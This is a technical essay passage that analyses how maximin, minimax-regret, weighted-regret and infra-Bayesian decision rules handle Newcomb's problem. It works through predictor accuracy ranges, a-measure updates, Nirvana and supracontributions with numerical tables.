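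More strangely, a maximin agent can turn down a bonus for not randomizing. Suppose the accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.6, so that one-boxing and two-boxing each guarantee 5, and flipping a coin between them guarantees 5.5. If the agent is offered a bonus of 0.3 for choosing either act without the coin, each act's guarantee rises only to 5.3, so the agent refuses the bonus and flips the coin. A Bayesian agent would never do this, whatever probabilities it assigned to the accuracies. With the bonus, the two acts average 5.8 at every accuracy, so it must expect at least 5.8 from one of them. A defender of maximin can reply that the maximin agent doesn't know which act that is.

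The agent must also act on the coin's result. If the coin picks one-boxing and the agent recalculates, one-boxing guarantees 5 and another flip guarantees 5.5, so it flips again, and so on. An agent that chooses a policy once and then follows it avoids this loop. Troffaes mentions that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against maximin in problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

Aryal and colleagues let their agent randomize in Newcomb's problem but told it the predictor's exact accuracy, so it never had a reason to hedge against a range of possible accuracies.

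### Minimizing the worst regret

The minimax regret rule is also a worst-case rule, but it uses regret instead of expected reward. For each policy, the agent finds the largest regret over the range of possible accuracies, and it chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Below an accuracy of 0.55, two-boxing is best, and a policy with one-boxing rate p falls short of it by p(11 − 20α). Above 0.55, one-boxing is best, and the policy falls short by (1 − p)(20α − 11). When the range straddles 0.55, the first shortfall is largest at L and the second at U. Raising p increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at

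p = (U − 0.55) / (U − L).

The agent one-boxes with a probability equal to the share of the range that lies above 0.55. For a range of 0.5 to 1, that probability is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. The table compares this policy with the others over the same range.

| Policy | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Guaranteed value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (p = 1) | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-boxing (p = 0) | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
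| Maximin (p = 0.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Minimax regret (p = 0.9) | 5.1 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Plain one-boxing has nearly as low a worst regret as the policy designed to minimize it, and it requires no randomization. The maximin hedge guarantees 0.5 more than one-boxing, but its worst regret is 3.5 higher. An agent that cannot randomize makes the same choice under either standard. Its worst regret is 11 − 20L if it one-boxes and 20U − 11 if it two-boxes, so it minimizes worst regret by one-boxing when L + U is above 1.1, which is also the maximin rule.

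One-boxing looks this good only because the range goes no lower than 0.5. Setting α = 0 in the formula for V describes the being that rewards greed. If the agent cannot rule out that being and the range runs from 0 to 1, one-boxing has a worst regret of 11. The minimax regret policy then one-boxes with probability 0.45 and has a worst regret of 4.95. The maximin hedge still earns 5.5 at every accuracy, and its worst regret of 5.5 is close to that minimum. The case for this hedge, a coin toss, is therefore much stronger than when the agent knows the accuracy is at least 0.5.

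A standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change which of the other options it chooses. In Denœux's investment example, the stock with the lowest maximum regret of the four available has a maximum regret of 26, and the runner-up has 27. Adding a fifth stock raises the first stock's maximum regret to 30 and leaves the runner-up's at 27, so the investor switches to the runner-up.

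This can happen with the boxes too. Suppose an agent that cannot randomize may take a ticket instead of the boxes. The ticket is worth 15 if the predictor guesses by coin flip, and its value falls linearly to zero as the predictor's accuracy rises to perfect. One-boxing now has a worst-case regret of 10, because it yields 5 against a coin-flipping predictor when the ticket would have yielded 15. The ticket also has a worst-case regret of 10, while two-boxing still has 9. An agent minimizing worst-case regret therefore takes both boxes, though it would take one box if the ticket were not offered. A maximin agent takes one box with or without the ticket.

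### Rules that leave the choice open

Maximin and minimax regret both settle on a policy however little the agent knows. Troffaes discusses two rules that may instead return a whole set of acceptable options. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. An option is *maximal* if no alternative is better under every distribution in the set. More exactly, a policy π is maximal if there is no alternative π′ for which

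min over P in C of [E_P(reward under π′) − E_P(reward under π)] > 0.

Every E-admissible option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible. Troffaes gives an example of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. It is the maximin choice, and it is maximal because no other single bet has a higher expected value across the whole range. Yet it is not E-admissible, because at each probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected value.

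If the range includes 0.55, every policy ties for best at that accuracy, so every p from 0 to 1 is E-admissible. If the range extends to both sides of 0.55, every p is also maximal, because changing p to raise the reward on one side lowers it on the other. Both rules then allow the maximin hedge on the two boxes, along with every other policy. If the whole range lies above 0.55, both rules allow only one-boxing, and if it lies below, only two-boxing.

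The result for E-admissibility depends on the credal set being convex. If an agent considered only a coin-flipping predictor and a perfect one, with no mixtures of them, only the two pure policies would be E-admissible. The mixture that gives the perfect predictor a probability of 0.1 has an average accuracy of 0.55, and including it makes every other policy E-admissible. The set also needs to be closed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that when a convex set is not closed, comparing options two at a time, as maximality does, can fail to identify the options that are best for some member of the set. Ranges that include both endpoints are closed, so they avoid this problem.

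Troffaes considers it an advantage of both rules that more definite beliefs never enlarge the set of acceptable options. For example, raising L from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the acceptable policies from all of them to one-boxing alone. But an agent with the wider range must still choose, and both rules allow it to take both boxes, which yields 9 less than one-boxing if the predictor is perfect. It therefore needs a further rule to protect it from large regret.

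### Weighted regret

A credal set either includes a distribution or excludes it, and all included distributions count equally, however badly they fit what the agent has seen. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, propose giving each distribution a weight from 0 to 1, with at least one distribution at 1. For each policy, the agent multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and takes the largest product. It then picks the policy whose largest product is smallest. This rule is the same as ordinary minimax expected regret when every weight is 1, and the same as expected utility maximization when there is only one distribution.

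When evidence arrives, the agent conditions each distribution on it, multiplies each weight by the probability that the distribution had given to the evidence, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Halpern and Leung's example is a robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one or ten of them. It can carry on, go back for new ones, or stop to check. The worst-case regret is 10,000 for carrying on or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks. A passer-by then mentions that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is more likely if only one is broken, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis drops to about 0.39. The weighted regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900, and the robot carries on. Without weights, the news would make no difference, because one and ten broken cupcakes would both still be possible.

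An agent without weights has the same trouble learning from a predictor's record. Suppose it considers a coin-flipping predictor and a perfect one, and has watched n correct forecasts of people who each chose one act outright. (Assume the predictor is as accurate about the agent as about them.) The coin-flipper's weight is now 1/2ⁿ, and the weighted rule sets the one-boxing rate at

p = 9 / (9 + 1/2ⁿ).

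This gives 0.9 before any observations and about 0.986 after three. One wrong forecast reduces the perfect predictor's weight to zero, and the agent then two-boxes. If the agent conditioned each distribution separately, it would stay at 0.9 under minimax regret, or at 0.5 under maximin, no matter how many correct forecasts it saw.

Halpern and Leung describe an alternative to weights, a method of Epstein and Schneider's that discards any distribution whose likelihood, divided by that of the best-fitting one, does not exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and an initial range of 0.5 to 1, six correct forecasts eliminate every accuracy below about 0.61, and a maximin agent switches from tossing the coin to one-boxing outright. Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

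Their later paper, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015), separates the options the agent can choose from those it uses to calculate regret. The agent could then make the same choice between the boxes even if the ticket were withdrawn, provided it still calculated regret as though the ticket were available.

A reader asked Vanessa Kosoy how Halpern and Leung's rule relates to infra-Bayesianism, which in its general form also attaches weights to distributions. Kosoy answered that the infra-Bayesian rule is a weighted version of maximin, and that minimax expected regret does not work well with learning. Kosoy thinks the closest thing to learning with minimax expected regret is the theory of adversarial bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payoffs an opponent may set. The corresponding regret is statistically intractable in environments where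 the agent's act changes its next state. Even for bandits, Kosoy sees a hidden assumption that the opponent is oblivious, meaning it does not respond to what the agent does.

A predictor breaks that assumption. Bandit regret compares the agent's total with what the best fixed act would have earned on the same sequence of payoffs. Over 100 rounds against a perfect predictor, a one-boxer earns 1,000. Two-boxing would have earned 1,100 from the same full boxes, so the one-boxer's measured regret is 100. A two-boxer earns only 100, but its measured regret is zero. An agent that learned to reduce this kind of regret would learn to take both boxes. The regrets in the table above avoid this problem because they are differences between policies at a given accuracy, and the contents of the box depend on the policy.

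Halpern and Leung's learning result still holds despite Kosoy's objection. If the observations come from a fixed distribution, as with repeated tosses of one biased coin, the weights almost surely concentrate on the distributions closest to it. Halpern and Leung say that their way of updating is unsuitable if the bias can change from toss to toss. The result therefore applies to an agent that only watches a predictor of constant accuracy, but difficulties arise when the agent's own acts affect what it will face later.

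### Predictors that punish randomizing

The coin guarantees 5.5 at every accuracy, but only if the forecast depends on the policy in the way the formula assumes. Nozick's predictor does not fit the formula because it penalizes conscious randomizing. His wording is broad enough to cover less obvious ways of randomizing, such as deciding to one-box if the next thing the agent sees is blue.

If this predictor detects the coin, the maximin agent finds the box empty and gets 1 half the time, averaging 0.5. The minimax regret policy, with p = 0.9, averages 0.1. Two-boxing outright would have earned 1, and one-boxing outright would have earned 10 if the predictor is otherwise perfect. In that case the maximin agent's regret is 9.5, which is more than the regret of either pure policy at any accuracy between 0.5 and 1. The agent allowed for every accuracy in that range but was wrong about how the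 predictor treats coins.

A predictor that forecasts the more likely act has no clear forecast at p = 0.5, where both acts are equally likely. Neal suggests that either forecast could then count as correct. The hedge would earn 10.5 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 0.5 if it forecast two-boxing.

Neal sees no good reason for Nozick's rule that the box is left empty for anyone who randomizes, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. People commonly randomize in games, and Neal thinks a statement of the problem should let them. This is a fair objection to the rule as part of a thought experiment, but it doesn't assure an agent that the predictor it faces will allow randomizing. Some agents also can't randomize, which is why Halpern and Leung don't assume that any mixture of available acts is itself available.

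A maximin agent could protect itself against a predictor that detects and punishes any randomizing by including that predictor in its credal set. Suppose the accuracy range is 0.5 to 1. Every policy that randomizes then has a lower expectation below 1, while one-boxing outright still guarantees 5, so the agent one-boxes. If the agent instead assigns probability x to the predictor being the punishing kind, and has Knightian uncertainty only about the accuracy, the coin guarantees 5.5 − 5x, which exceeds the 5 from one-boxing only when x is below 0.1.

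## Worst-case choice when there may be no predictor

A range of accuracies that starts at 0.5 covers only one case without a predictor, in which a fair coin flip determines whether the opaque box is full. Someone might instead have chosen the box's contents for reasons the agent knows nothing about.

### Two kinds of absence

With the fair coin, two-boxing earns 6 and one-boxing earns 5.

In the other kind of absence, the box is full with probability q, whatever the agent's policy. A policy with one-boxing rate p then has an expected payoff of 10q + 1 − p. If the agent knows nothing about the contents, its credal set contains every q from 0 to 1. The worst case for any policy is q = 0, where the box is always empty, so the lower expectation is 1 − p. A maximin agent therefore takes both boxes, which guarantees it at least 1.

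Two-boxing is right in both cases, since it pays 1 more than one-boxing at every q. But the worst-case agent values the game at 6 in the coin case and at only 1 when the contents are unknown. A Bayesian who spreads its belief evenly over q has an average q of 0.5, so it values both cases at 6.

One agent in the previous section allowed for every accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and tossed a coin to guarantee an average of 5.5. Its set did not include the possibility of unknown contents, and if the box is always empty, it averages 0.5.

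One possible reason not to average over q, as the Bayesian does, is Kosoy's objection in the interview with Filan (2021) that Bayesian agents, which can use only hypotheses they can compute, hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. This could matter over a long series of boxes filled by a complicated rule. It matters little for a single pair of boxes, because one number describes the chance that the box is full, and a Bayesian that knows there is no predictor makes the same choice whatever number it picks.

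### The pessimistic fallback

Suppose the agent also cannot rule out a perfect predictor, and has no probabilities to assign to the possibilities. Two-boxing still guarantees 1, since the transparent box holds 1 under every mechanism. A policy that one-boxes with probability p > 0 guarantees at most 1 − p, because the opaque box may always be empty, so the agent takes both boxes.

Adding stranger possibilities to the set, such as the being that rewards greed and the predictor that punishes coin-tossing, doesn't change the worst-case choice. Two-boxing still guarantees 1, and every other policy guarantees less. Two-boxing is therefore the agent's fallback when it can rule out little about the predictor. If the predictor is real and perfect, the agent earns 1 from this fallback when 10 was available.

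Whether such a fallback is sensible depends on the payoffs. In the betting game from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Ingrid's fallback was to refuse every bet, which gave up a possible gain of 0.05 to avoid a loss of 0.475. Even a Bayesian would refuse if it thought the probability that Omega picks questions the Bayesian would get wrong was above about 0.095. The fallback is harder to justify with the two boxes, where a Bayesian would adopt it only if it were more than 90% confident that there was no predictor.

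### A perfect predictor or none

Suppose the agent knows a little about the box's contents and considers two hypotheses. Either the predictor is perfect, or there is no predictor and the box is full with probability at least t. The agent does not assign probabilities to these hypotheses.

Under the perfect predictor, a policy earns 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p. Without a predictor, the worst case is that the box is full with probability exactly t, and the policy earns 1 + 10t − p. The lower expectation is the smaller of these:

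min(1 + 9p, 1 + 10t − p).

The first term rises with p and the second falls, so the minimum is highest where they are equal, at

p = t.

The agent one-boxes with probability exactly t, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1 + 9t. If it one-boxes with probability p, a perfect predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Without a predictor, the box is full with probability at least t, so the worst-case chance that it is full is the smaller of p and t. While p is below t, each increase of 0.01 in p raises the guaranteed expected payoff by 0.09. Raising p above t doesn't improve the worst-case chance of a full box and only makes the agent more likely to give up the transparent box.

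| Least chance t of a full box without a predictor | One-boxing rate | Guarantee | Regret if the predictor is perfect | Regret if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The first row is the pessimistic fallback. In the middle row, the agent knows that the box is full at least a tenth of the time when there is no predictor, which recovers only 0.9 of the 9 that the fallback gives up. The last row has the same one-boxing rate and guarantee as the hedge against an unknown accuracy, because the worst case when there is no predictor is then a fair coin.

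An agent that cannot randomize does better against the perfect predictor than one that can, once t is large enough. It one-boxes when t is above 0.1, because one-boxing guarantees 10t and two-boxing guarantees 1. At t = 0.5 its guarantee is 5, slightly below the 5.5 guaranteed to the agent with the coin. If the predictor is real, though, it collects the full 10, while the agent with the coin collects 5.5 on average.

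A less accurate predictor makes the agent more reluctant to one-box when t is low. At an accuracy of 0.9, the predictor fills the box for a two-boxer a tenth of the time, and the maximin agent always takes both boxes when t is 0.1 or less. At t = 0.5, it still one-boxes half the time.

### An irrelevant number that decides the choice

It is odd that t matters, because without a predictor the contents of the box add the same amount to every policy's payoff. A Bayesian can therefore ignore them.

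An agent that minimizes its worst regret can ignore them too. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of one-boxing with probability p falls short of always one-boxing by 9(1 − p). Without a predictor, it falls short of two-boxing by p, whether the box is usually full or always empty. The two shortfalls are equal at p = 0.9, so the agent one-boxes nine times in ten whatever t is, just as it did when the accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 1. Its worst regret is again 0.9, compared with 9 for a maximin agent at t = 0. But the policy guarantees little. If the box is always empty, it averages 0.1, whereas two-boxing would have guaranteed 1.

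The maximin agent's sensitivity to t makes it behave strangely. Suppose that t is 0 and a sponsor promises the agent 10 if there was no predictor, whichever boxes it took. The promise doesn't change which act is better in either situation, or by how much. But without a predictor, a policy now earns at least 11 − p, which is never below the 1 + 9p that it earns with the perfect predictor. The perfect predictor is therefore the worst case, and the agent switches from always taking both boxes to always taking one. A promise of 5 would have made it one-box half the time.

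The sponsor's promise affects the maximin agent only because the agent compares the absolute level of its reward across situations that it cannot influence. A defender of maximin can say that the agent is like someone who has bought insurance. Its worst case used to be an empty box, and now that the sponsor covers that case, it can try for the 10. This defense has some merit, since people with savings do take risks that others avoid. But a Bayesian can explain their behavior by supposing that extra money matters less to them, and the rewards here already measure what the agent cares about.

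### Putting weights on the hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent need not leave the two hypotheses unweighted. Kosoy described the calculation to Filan: the agent finds the minimum expected value inside each hypothesis, and then averages those minimums using its prior. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of a policy π is

Σ wᵢ × min over P in Cᵢ of E_P(reward under π).

Let the perfect predictor have weight w and the absent one 1 − w. The value of a policy is then

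w(1 + 9p) + (1 − w)(1 + 10t − p) = 1 + 10t(1 − w) + p(10w − 1).

The agent one-boxes when w is above 0.1 and two-boxes when it is below, as a Bayesian would. It has no reason to toss a coin, because the value is linear in p. The value of t does not affect the choice. For example, at w = 0.2 and t = 0, one-boxing is worth 2 and two-boxing 1, and at t = 0.5 they are worth 6 and 5.

So an agent can assume the worst about the contents of the box without taking both boxes. It chose the cautious fallback because it assigned no probabilities to whether the predictor exists. Aryal and colleagues' agent can use two kinds of mixture. A classical mixture gives each component a weight, while a Knightian mixture pools the components and judges a policy by the worst of them. The agent can nest one kind inside the other, so its designer has to decide which kind to use for each thing the agent is unsure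 of.

Kosoy also gave an equivalent description in which the agent applies maximin to a single credal set. This set contains every weighted average that can be formed by taking one distribution from each hypothesis. With w = 0.2, every member assigns probability 0.2 to the predictor being present, and the members differ only in the probabilities they assign to the box's contents when the predictor is absent. An agent with unweighted hypotheses also applies maximin, but its set has members with every w from 0 to 1.

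There are also sets in between. An agent might not know what weight to give the perfect predictor but be confident that it should be at least 0.2. If t is 0, the lowest weight is the worst case for every policy that one-boxes with positive probability. One-boxing is then worth at least 2, so the agent one-boxes. More generally, it always one-boxes if its lowest weight is above 0.1. If its weights range from below 0.1 to above it, the agent one-boxes with probability t, exactly as it would if it had no weights.

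Although the Bayesian and the infra-Bayesian agent share a threshold for one-boxing, they can choose differently when offered a third option. Suppose both may take a sure payment of 3 instead of playing, and both give the perfect predictor a weight of 0.2. The Bayesian assumes that without a predictor the box is full half the time, so it values one-boxing at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 and plays. The infra-Bayesian agent has no estimate of the contents (t = 0), so it values one-boxing at 0.2 × 10 = 2 and takes the payment. If the weight of 0.2 is right and the box is always empty without a predictor, the Bayesian gets 1 less on average than if it had taken the payment. If the Bayesian is also right about the contents, the infra-Bayesian agent gets 3 less on average than if it had played. The agents make the same choice between the boxes because the expected contents without a predictor add the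 same amount to the values of one-boxing and two-boxing, but those contents add nothing to the value of the sure payment.

### Are worst-case agents paranoid?

Critics call worst-case choice paranoid because the agent treats everything it doesn't know as though an enemy controlled it. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism is "sort of pessimistic", in that the agent imagines itself in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a real zero-sum game this gives optimal performance, because the opponent does want the worst for the agent. Omega in the betting game is an opponent of this kind. But Newcomb's problem gives the predictor no stake in the agent's losses, and whoever left an empty box may not have been thinking of the agent.

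The charge is fair for the fallback. Suppose the agent meets many pairs of boxes, of which a fraction f have a perfect predictor behind them and the rest have an empty opaque box. The fallback earns 1 every time, while one-boxing averages 10f. If half the pairs have a predictor, the fallback earns 4 less per encounter on average, and it does better than one-boxing only if fewer than one in ten do. Aryal and colleagues measured a similar loss in a different problem, where an agent that did not weight a rare danger by its probability did much worse than Bayesian agents in mostly safe worlds.

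A related complaint is that a large enough set can leave the agent with no basis for choosing. The sets above still led to a definite choice, the fallback. But suppose the agent adds a hypothesis in which a thief takes all its winnings whatever it does. Every policy then has a lower expectation of 0, so all policies tie and maximin offers no guidance, even though the thief gives the agent no reason to prefer one act to another.

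One answer is to use narrower sets. An agent should not include a possibility merely because it cannot disprove it, and if it has some evidence about the contents of the box, it can raise t. On these numbers, raising t helps only slowly. Each increase of 0.1 cuts regret by 0.9, and the agent one-boxes outright only at t = 1, when it is certain that the box would be full without a predictor. Narrowing the range of w works much better, because the agent need only exclude weights of 0.1 and below. Either way, a narrower set might leave out the truth. If the agent assumes that t is 0.1 but the box is always empty, it averages 0.9. That is 1.0 less than the 1.9 it had counted on, but its regret is only 0.1, the extra amount it would have earned by two-boxing.

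Weighting the hypotheses is a better answer to the charge of paranoia, and it also handles the thief. Every policy is worth 0 under the thief hypothesis, so that hypothesis doesn't affect which policy is best. If the thief has a weight of 0.5, the perfect predictor 0.2 and the always-empty box 0.3, one-boxing gains 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 under the predictor hypothesis and loses 0.3 under the empty-box hypothesis. The agent therefore one-boxes, and it would still do so if the thief were far more likely, as long as the ratio between the other two weights stayed the same.

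Weights also let an infra-Bayesian agent allow for great ignorance about the mechanism with little effect on how it compares the two choices. The agent can put every possible mechanism into one hypothesis, under which anything might determine the contents of the box, instead of listing each mechanism separately. That hypothesis includes the being that rewards greed, but its lower expectation is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing, just as for a box with unknown contents. If its weight is v, it counts against one-boxing by only v.

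A Bayesian that gave the same weight v specifically to the greed-rewarding being would count 11v against one-boxing. If the remaining weight went to an empty box, this Bayesian would one-box only if w were above 0.1 + v, while the infra-Bayesian agent would still need only w above 0.1. The infra-Bayesian agent has the lower threshold here because it minimizes separately for each policy, so it never credits two-boxing with the 11 that the greed-rewarding being would pay. It isn't necessarily more successful, since one-boxing forgoes that 11 if the being exists.

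A hypothesis with enormous stakes can determine an agent's choice even if the agent gives it little weight. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that a being fines one-boxers 1,000. The expected fine is 10, but even with a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth only 9 more than two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. A Bayesian with the same weight would do the same, so this problem is not specific to worst-case choice.

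The remaining reply is that the guarantee itself justifies choosing by the worst case. If the true situation is in the agent's set, the agent earns at least its lower expectation on average, and a Bayesian with a mistaken prior has no such assurance. The value of this guarantee varies greatly with t. At t = 0.5 the unweighted agent is guaranteed 5.5, which is more than either pure act guarantees. At t = 0 it is guaranteed only 1, the contents of the transparent box, and it would have to be strongly averse to leaving with nothing to give up as much as 9 for that.

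Once the hypotheses have weights, the guarantee covers only the average payoff. At w = 0.2 and t = 0, one-boxing has a value of 2, but an agent that finds no predictor and an empty box gets 0. The value of 2 is the minimum average payoff across situations in which the predictor is real a fifth of the time, and it is only as reliable as that weight. In the choice between the boxes, this agent loses exactly as much from a mistaken weight as a Bayesian would.

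## How an infra-Bayesian agent represents a predictor

An infra-Bayesian agent puts weights on its hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Credal sets are enough for this when the agent makes a single choice, but if it observes something first, a maximin agent that updates each distribution separately can abandon a good plan halfway through. Infra-Bayesianism attaches two numbers to each distribution to keep plans consistent. The calculations so far also let the probabilities depend on the agent's policy, whereas the environments of ordinary learning theory respond only to the agent's actions. Infra-Bayesianism uses an imaginary reward to make these ordinary environments behave like predictors.

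### A scale and a constant

Halpern and Leung's weights record how well each distribution predicted the agent's observations. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the same information by not scaling each distribution's total back up to 1 after an observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, their total masses become 0.5 and 0.01.

With maximin, this step alone would backfire, because the distribution that predicted the observation badly would nearly always be the worst case. Any expected reward calculated with a mass of 0.01 is tiny, but only because almost all of the distribution's original mass was on possibilities that the agent has now ruled out. The agent therefore also has to remember how much expected reward those possibilities contributed.

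An *a-measure*, short for affine measure, records both things. Aryal and colleagues write it as a pair

a = (λμ, b),

where μ is a probability distribution over histories (complete sequences of actions and observations), λ is a scale of at least 0, and b is a constant of at least 0. The a-measure gives a reward function f the value

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation of f over a set of a-measures is the smallest of these values. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. Kosoy and Appel call a set of a-measures an *infradistribution* if it is closed, convex and normalized, and meets a few more technical conditions. A set is normalized if, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lower expectation is 0 when every history has reward 0 and 1 when every history has reward 1.

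### Updating without changing the plan

When the agent observes an event L, it replaces each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL is the part of μ in which L happens, and g gives the reward of each history. The term λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected reward from the histories that the agent has ruled out. The update moves this amount from the distribution to the constant. The agent then renormalizes by subtracting one number from every value and dividing the result by another. It uses the same two numbers for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

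For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets to play for the boxes or is sent home. The agent considers two cases and assigns them no probabilities. Either there is a perfect predictor and the agent receives nothing if sent home, or there is no predictor, the opaque box is always empty, and the agent receives 10 if sent home. Before the toss, the agent's plans have these expected values.

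| Plan | Perfect predictor, no payment | Empty box, payment of 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if it plays | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-box if it plays | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to one-box, and then the coin comes up in its favour. If it conditions each case separately, one-boxing is worth 10 with the predictor and 0 without, while two-boxing is worth 1 either way. A maximin agent would now take both boxes, even though this result was equally likely in both cases.

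The a-measure update prevents the switch. Both cases keep a mass of 0.5, but the constant is 0 in the predictor case and 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the empty-box case. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0 = 5 in the predictor case and 0.5 × 0 + 5 = 5 in the empty-box case, while two-boxing is worth 0.5 and 5.5, as in the table. After dividing by 0.5 to restore normalization, one-boxing is worth 10 in both cases, and two-boxing is worth 1 and 11. The payment that the agent can no longer receive affects its choice just as the sponsor's promise of 10 did earlier.

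Appel and Kosoy prove that this works in general. If the agent prefers one way of continuing to another after the update, then it preferred the plan containing it at the start, and the same holds for ties. The agent divides by the difference between two lower expectations, one calculated as if every remaining history had the maximum value and the other as if every one had the minimum. If the set contains a single distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, and the procedure is Bayes' rule. An agent with a prior over several hypotheses multiplies the weight of each by the difference calculated for that hypothesis, much as a Bayesian multiplies by a likelihood.

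One-boxing because of money that is no longer on offer may seem odd. A reader raised a similar objection with Appel and Kosoy, asking why an agent that has seen the coin should defer to its earlier self. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that bounds on a learning agent's regret are evaluated from the point of view of the prior, so an agent designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. In the example, sticking to the plan secures the guarantee of 5 before the toss. But if the opaque box is empty, an agent that gets to play and sticks to the plan leaves with 0 instead of 1.

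To calculate the constant in the update, the agent also needs to know how much reward it would have received in histories that did not happen, which depends on what it would have done in them. Appel and Kosoy treat this requirement as a theoretical standard that real agents do not fully meet.

### Nirvana

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation from the history so far and the agent's latest action. A predictor doesn't fit this definition because its forecast depends on the agent's policy, including actions the agent has not yet taken. Appel and Kosoy build a predictor out of ordinary environments in four steps.

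1. List every policy that the predictor might forecast. With the boxes, these are one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. For each policy, describe an environment in which the predictor has forecast it, whatever the agent actually does. One environment then has 10 in the opaque box, and the other has nothing in it.
3. Add a rule to each environment that sends the agent to *Nirvana*, an imaginary outcome with infinite reward, if it ever departs from the forecast policy.
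4. Put all the environments into one set, assign them no probabilities, and judge each policy by its worst case.

The rewards for the two boxes are then as follows.

| | Environment with one-boxing forecast | Environment with two-boxing forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Agent two-boxes | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box and expects 10. Without Nirvana, the cells where the forecast is wrong would hold 0 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing. The worst-case payoffs would then be 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. Replacing the 0 with infinity raises the worst case for one-boxing to 10, the payoff when the forecast is correct.

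Appel and Kosoy describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst environment for it. Murphy never picks an environment in which the agent would reach Nirvana, so the forecast in the chosen environment is always correct. The agent's policy therefore influences the forecast, even though no single environment in the set depends on the policy. Appel warns against taking Murphy literally, because Murphy only stands for the minimum in the formula.

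The agent also doesn't pursue Nirvana. Appel and Kosoy require that, for every policy, the set contain at least one environment in which the agent has no chance of reaching Nirvana. If some policy lacked such an environment, the agent would neglect everything else for a reward that doesn't exist. Replacing Nirvana with a finite reward of 10 or more would work equally well for these boxes, though not for every problem.

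The construction fails if the agent can randomize. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing has a chance of departing from either forecast, so its expected reward is infinite in both environments and it would prefer the coin to one-boxing. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic policies. In their framework, an agent randomizes by sending a request to a device in the environment and acting on its output. The device may be biased or broken, and a predictor may be able to read it. Using a coin to choose between the boxes then becomes a third policy with its own forecast. It is worth 5.5 if a perfect predictor responds by filling the box half the time, and 0.5 if the predictor, like Nozick's, leaves the box empty.

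Representing a noisy predictor requires only a small change. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, the box is full with probability 0.9 in the environment where one-boxing is forecast, and with probability 0.1 in the environment where two-boxing is forecast. The agent reaches Nirvana if it departs from the forecast policy, but not if noise alone puts the wrong amount in the box. One-boxing then has a worst-case value of 9 and two-boxing a worst-case value of 2, the same as in the ordinary calculation.

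An agent can also store the result without Nirvana, as a map from each policy to the set of a-measures it could lead to. Appel and Kosoy call this map a *belief function*. For a perfect predictor, it assigns 10 to one-boxing and 1 to two-boxing, both with certainty. Appel and Kosoy show how to translate between a belief function and a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana, as long as the problem is pseudocausal. This roughly means that an agent whose policy is wrongly forecast has some chance of proving the forecast wrong.

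### Treating a wrong forecast as a contradiction

Gelb's 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* avoids infinite rewards, which are awkward to work with. Its basic object is a *contribution*, which is like a probability distribution except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Gelb interprets the shortfall as the probability of a logical contradiction. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes zero. If it includes a contribution, it also includes every smaller one.

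Gelb works with losses between 0 and 1, so the worst case is the largest expected loss, and the agent chooses the policy that minimizes it. Missing mass adds nothing to the expected loss, so Murphy gains nothing from a contradiction, and including the smaller contributions never changes the worst case.

Gelb models a predictor by making the forecast policy part of a hidden state. At the start of each round, the agent has no information about which policy the state contains. If the agent's action matches the forecast policy, the next observation follows the usual rules of the problem. If it doesn't match, the only contribution allowed is zero, so all the mass disappears and the history ends.

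In the two-box problem, let winning 10 be a loss of 0 and winning 1 a loss of 0.9. We don't need to assign a loss to winning 11, because a two-boxer never finds a full box in this model. One-boxing has an expected loss of 0 under either forecast, since the mass has disappeared if the forecast is two-boxing. Two-boxing has an expected loss of 0 if the forecast is one-boxing and 0.9 if it is two-boxing. The worst-case expected loss is 0 for one-boxing and 0.9 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

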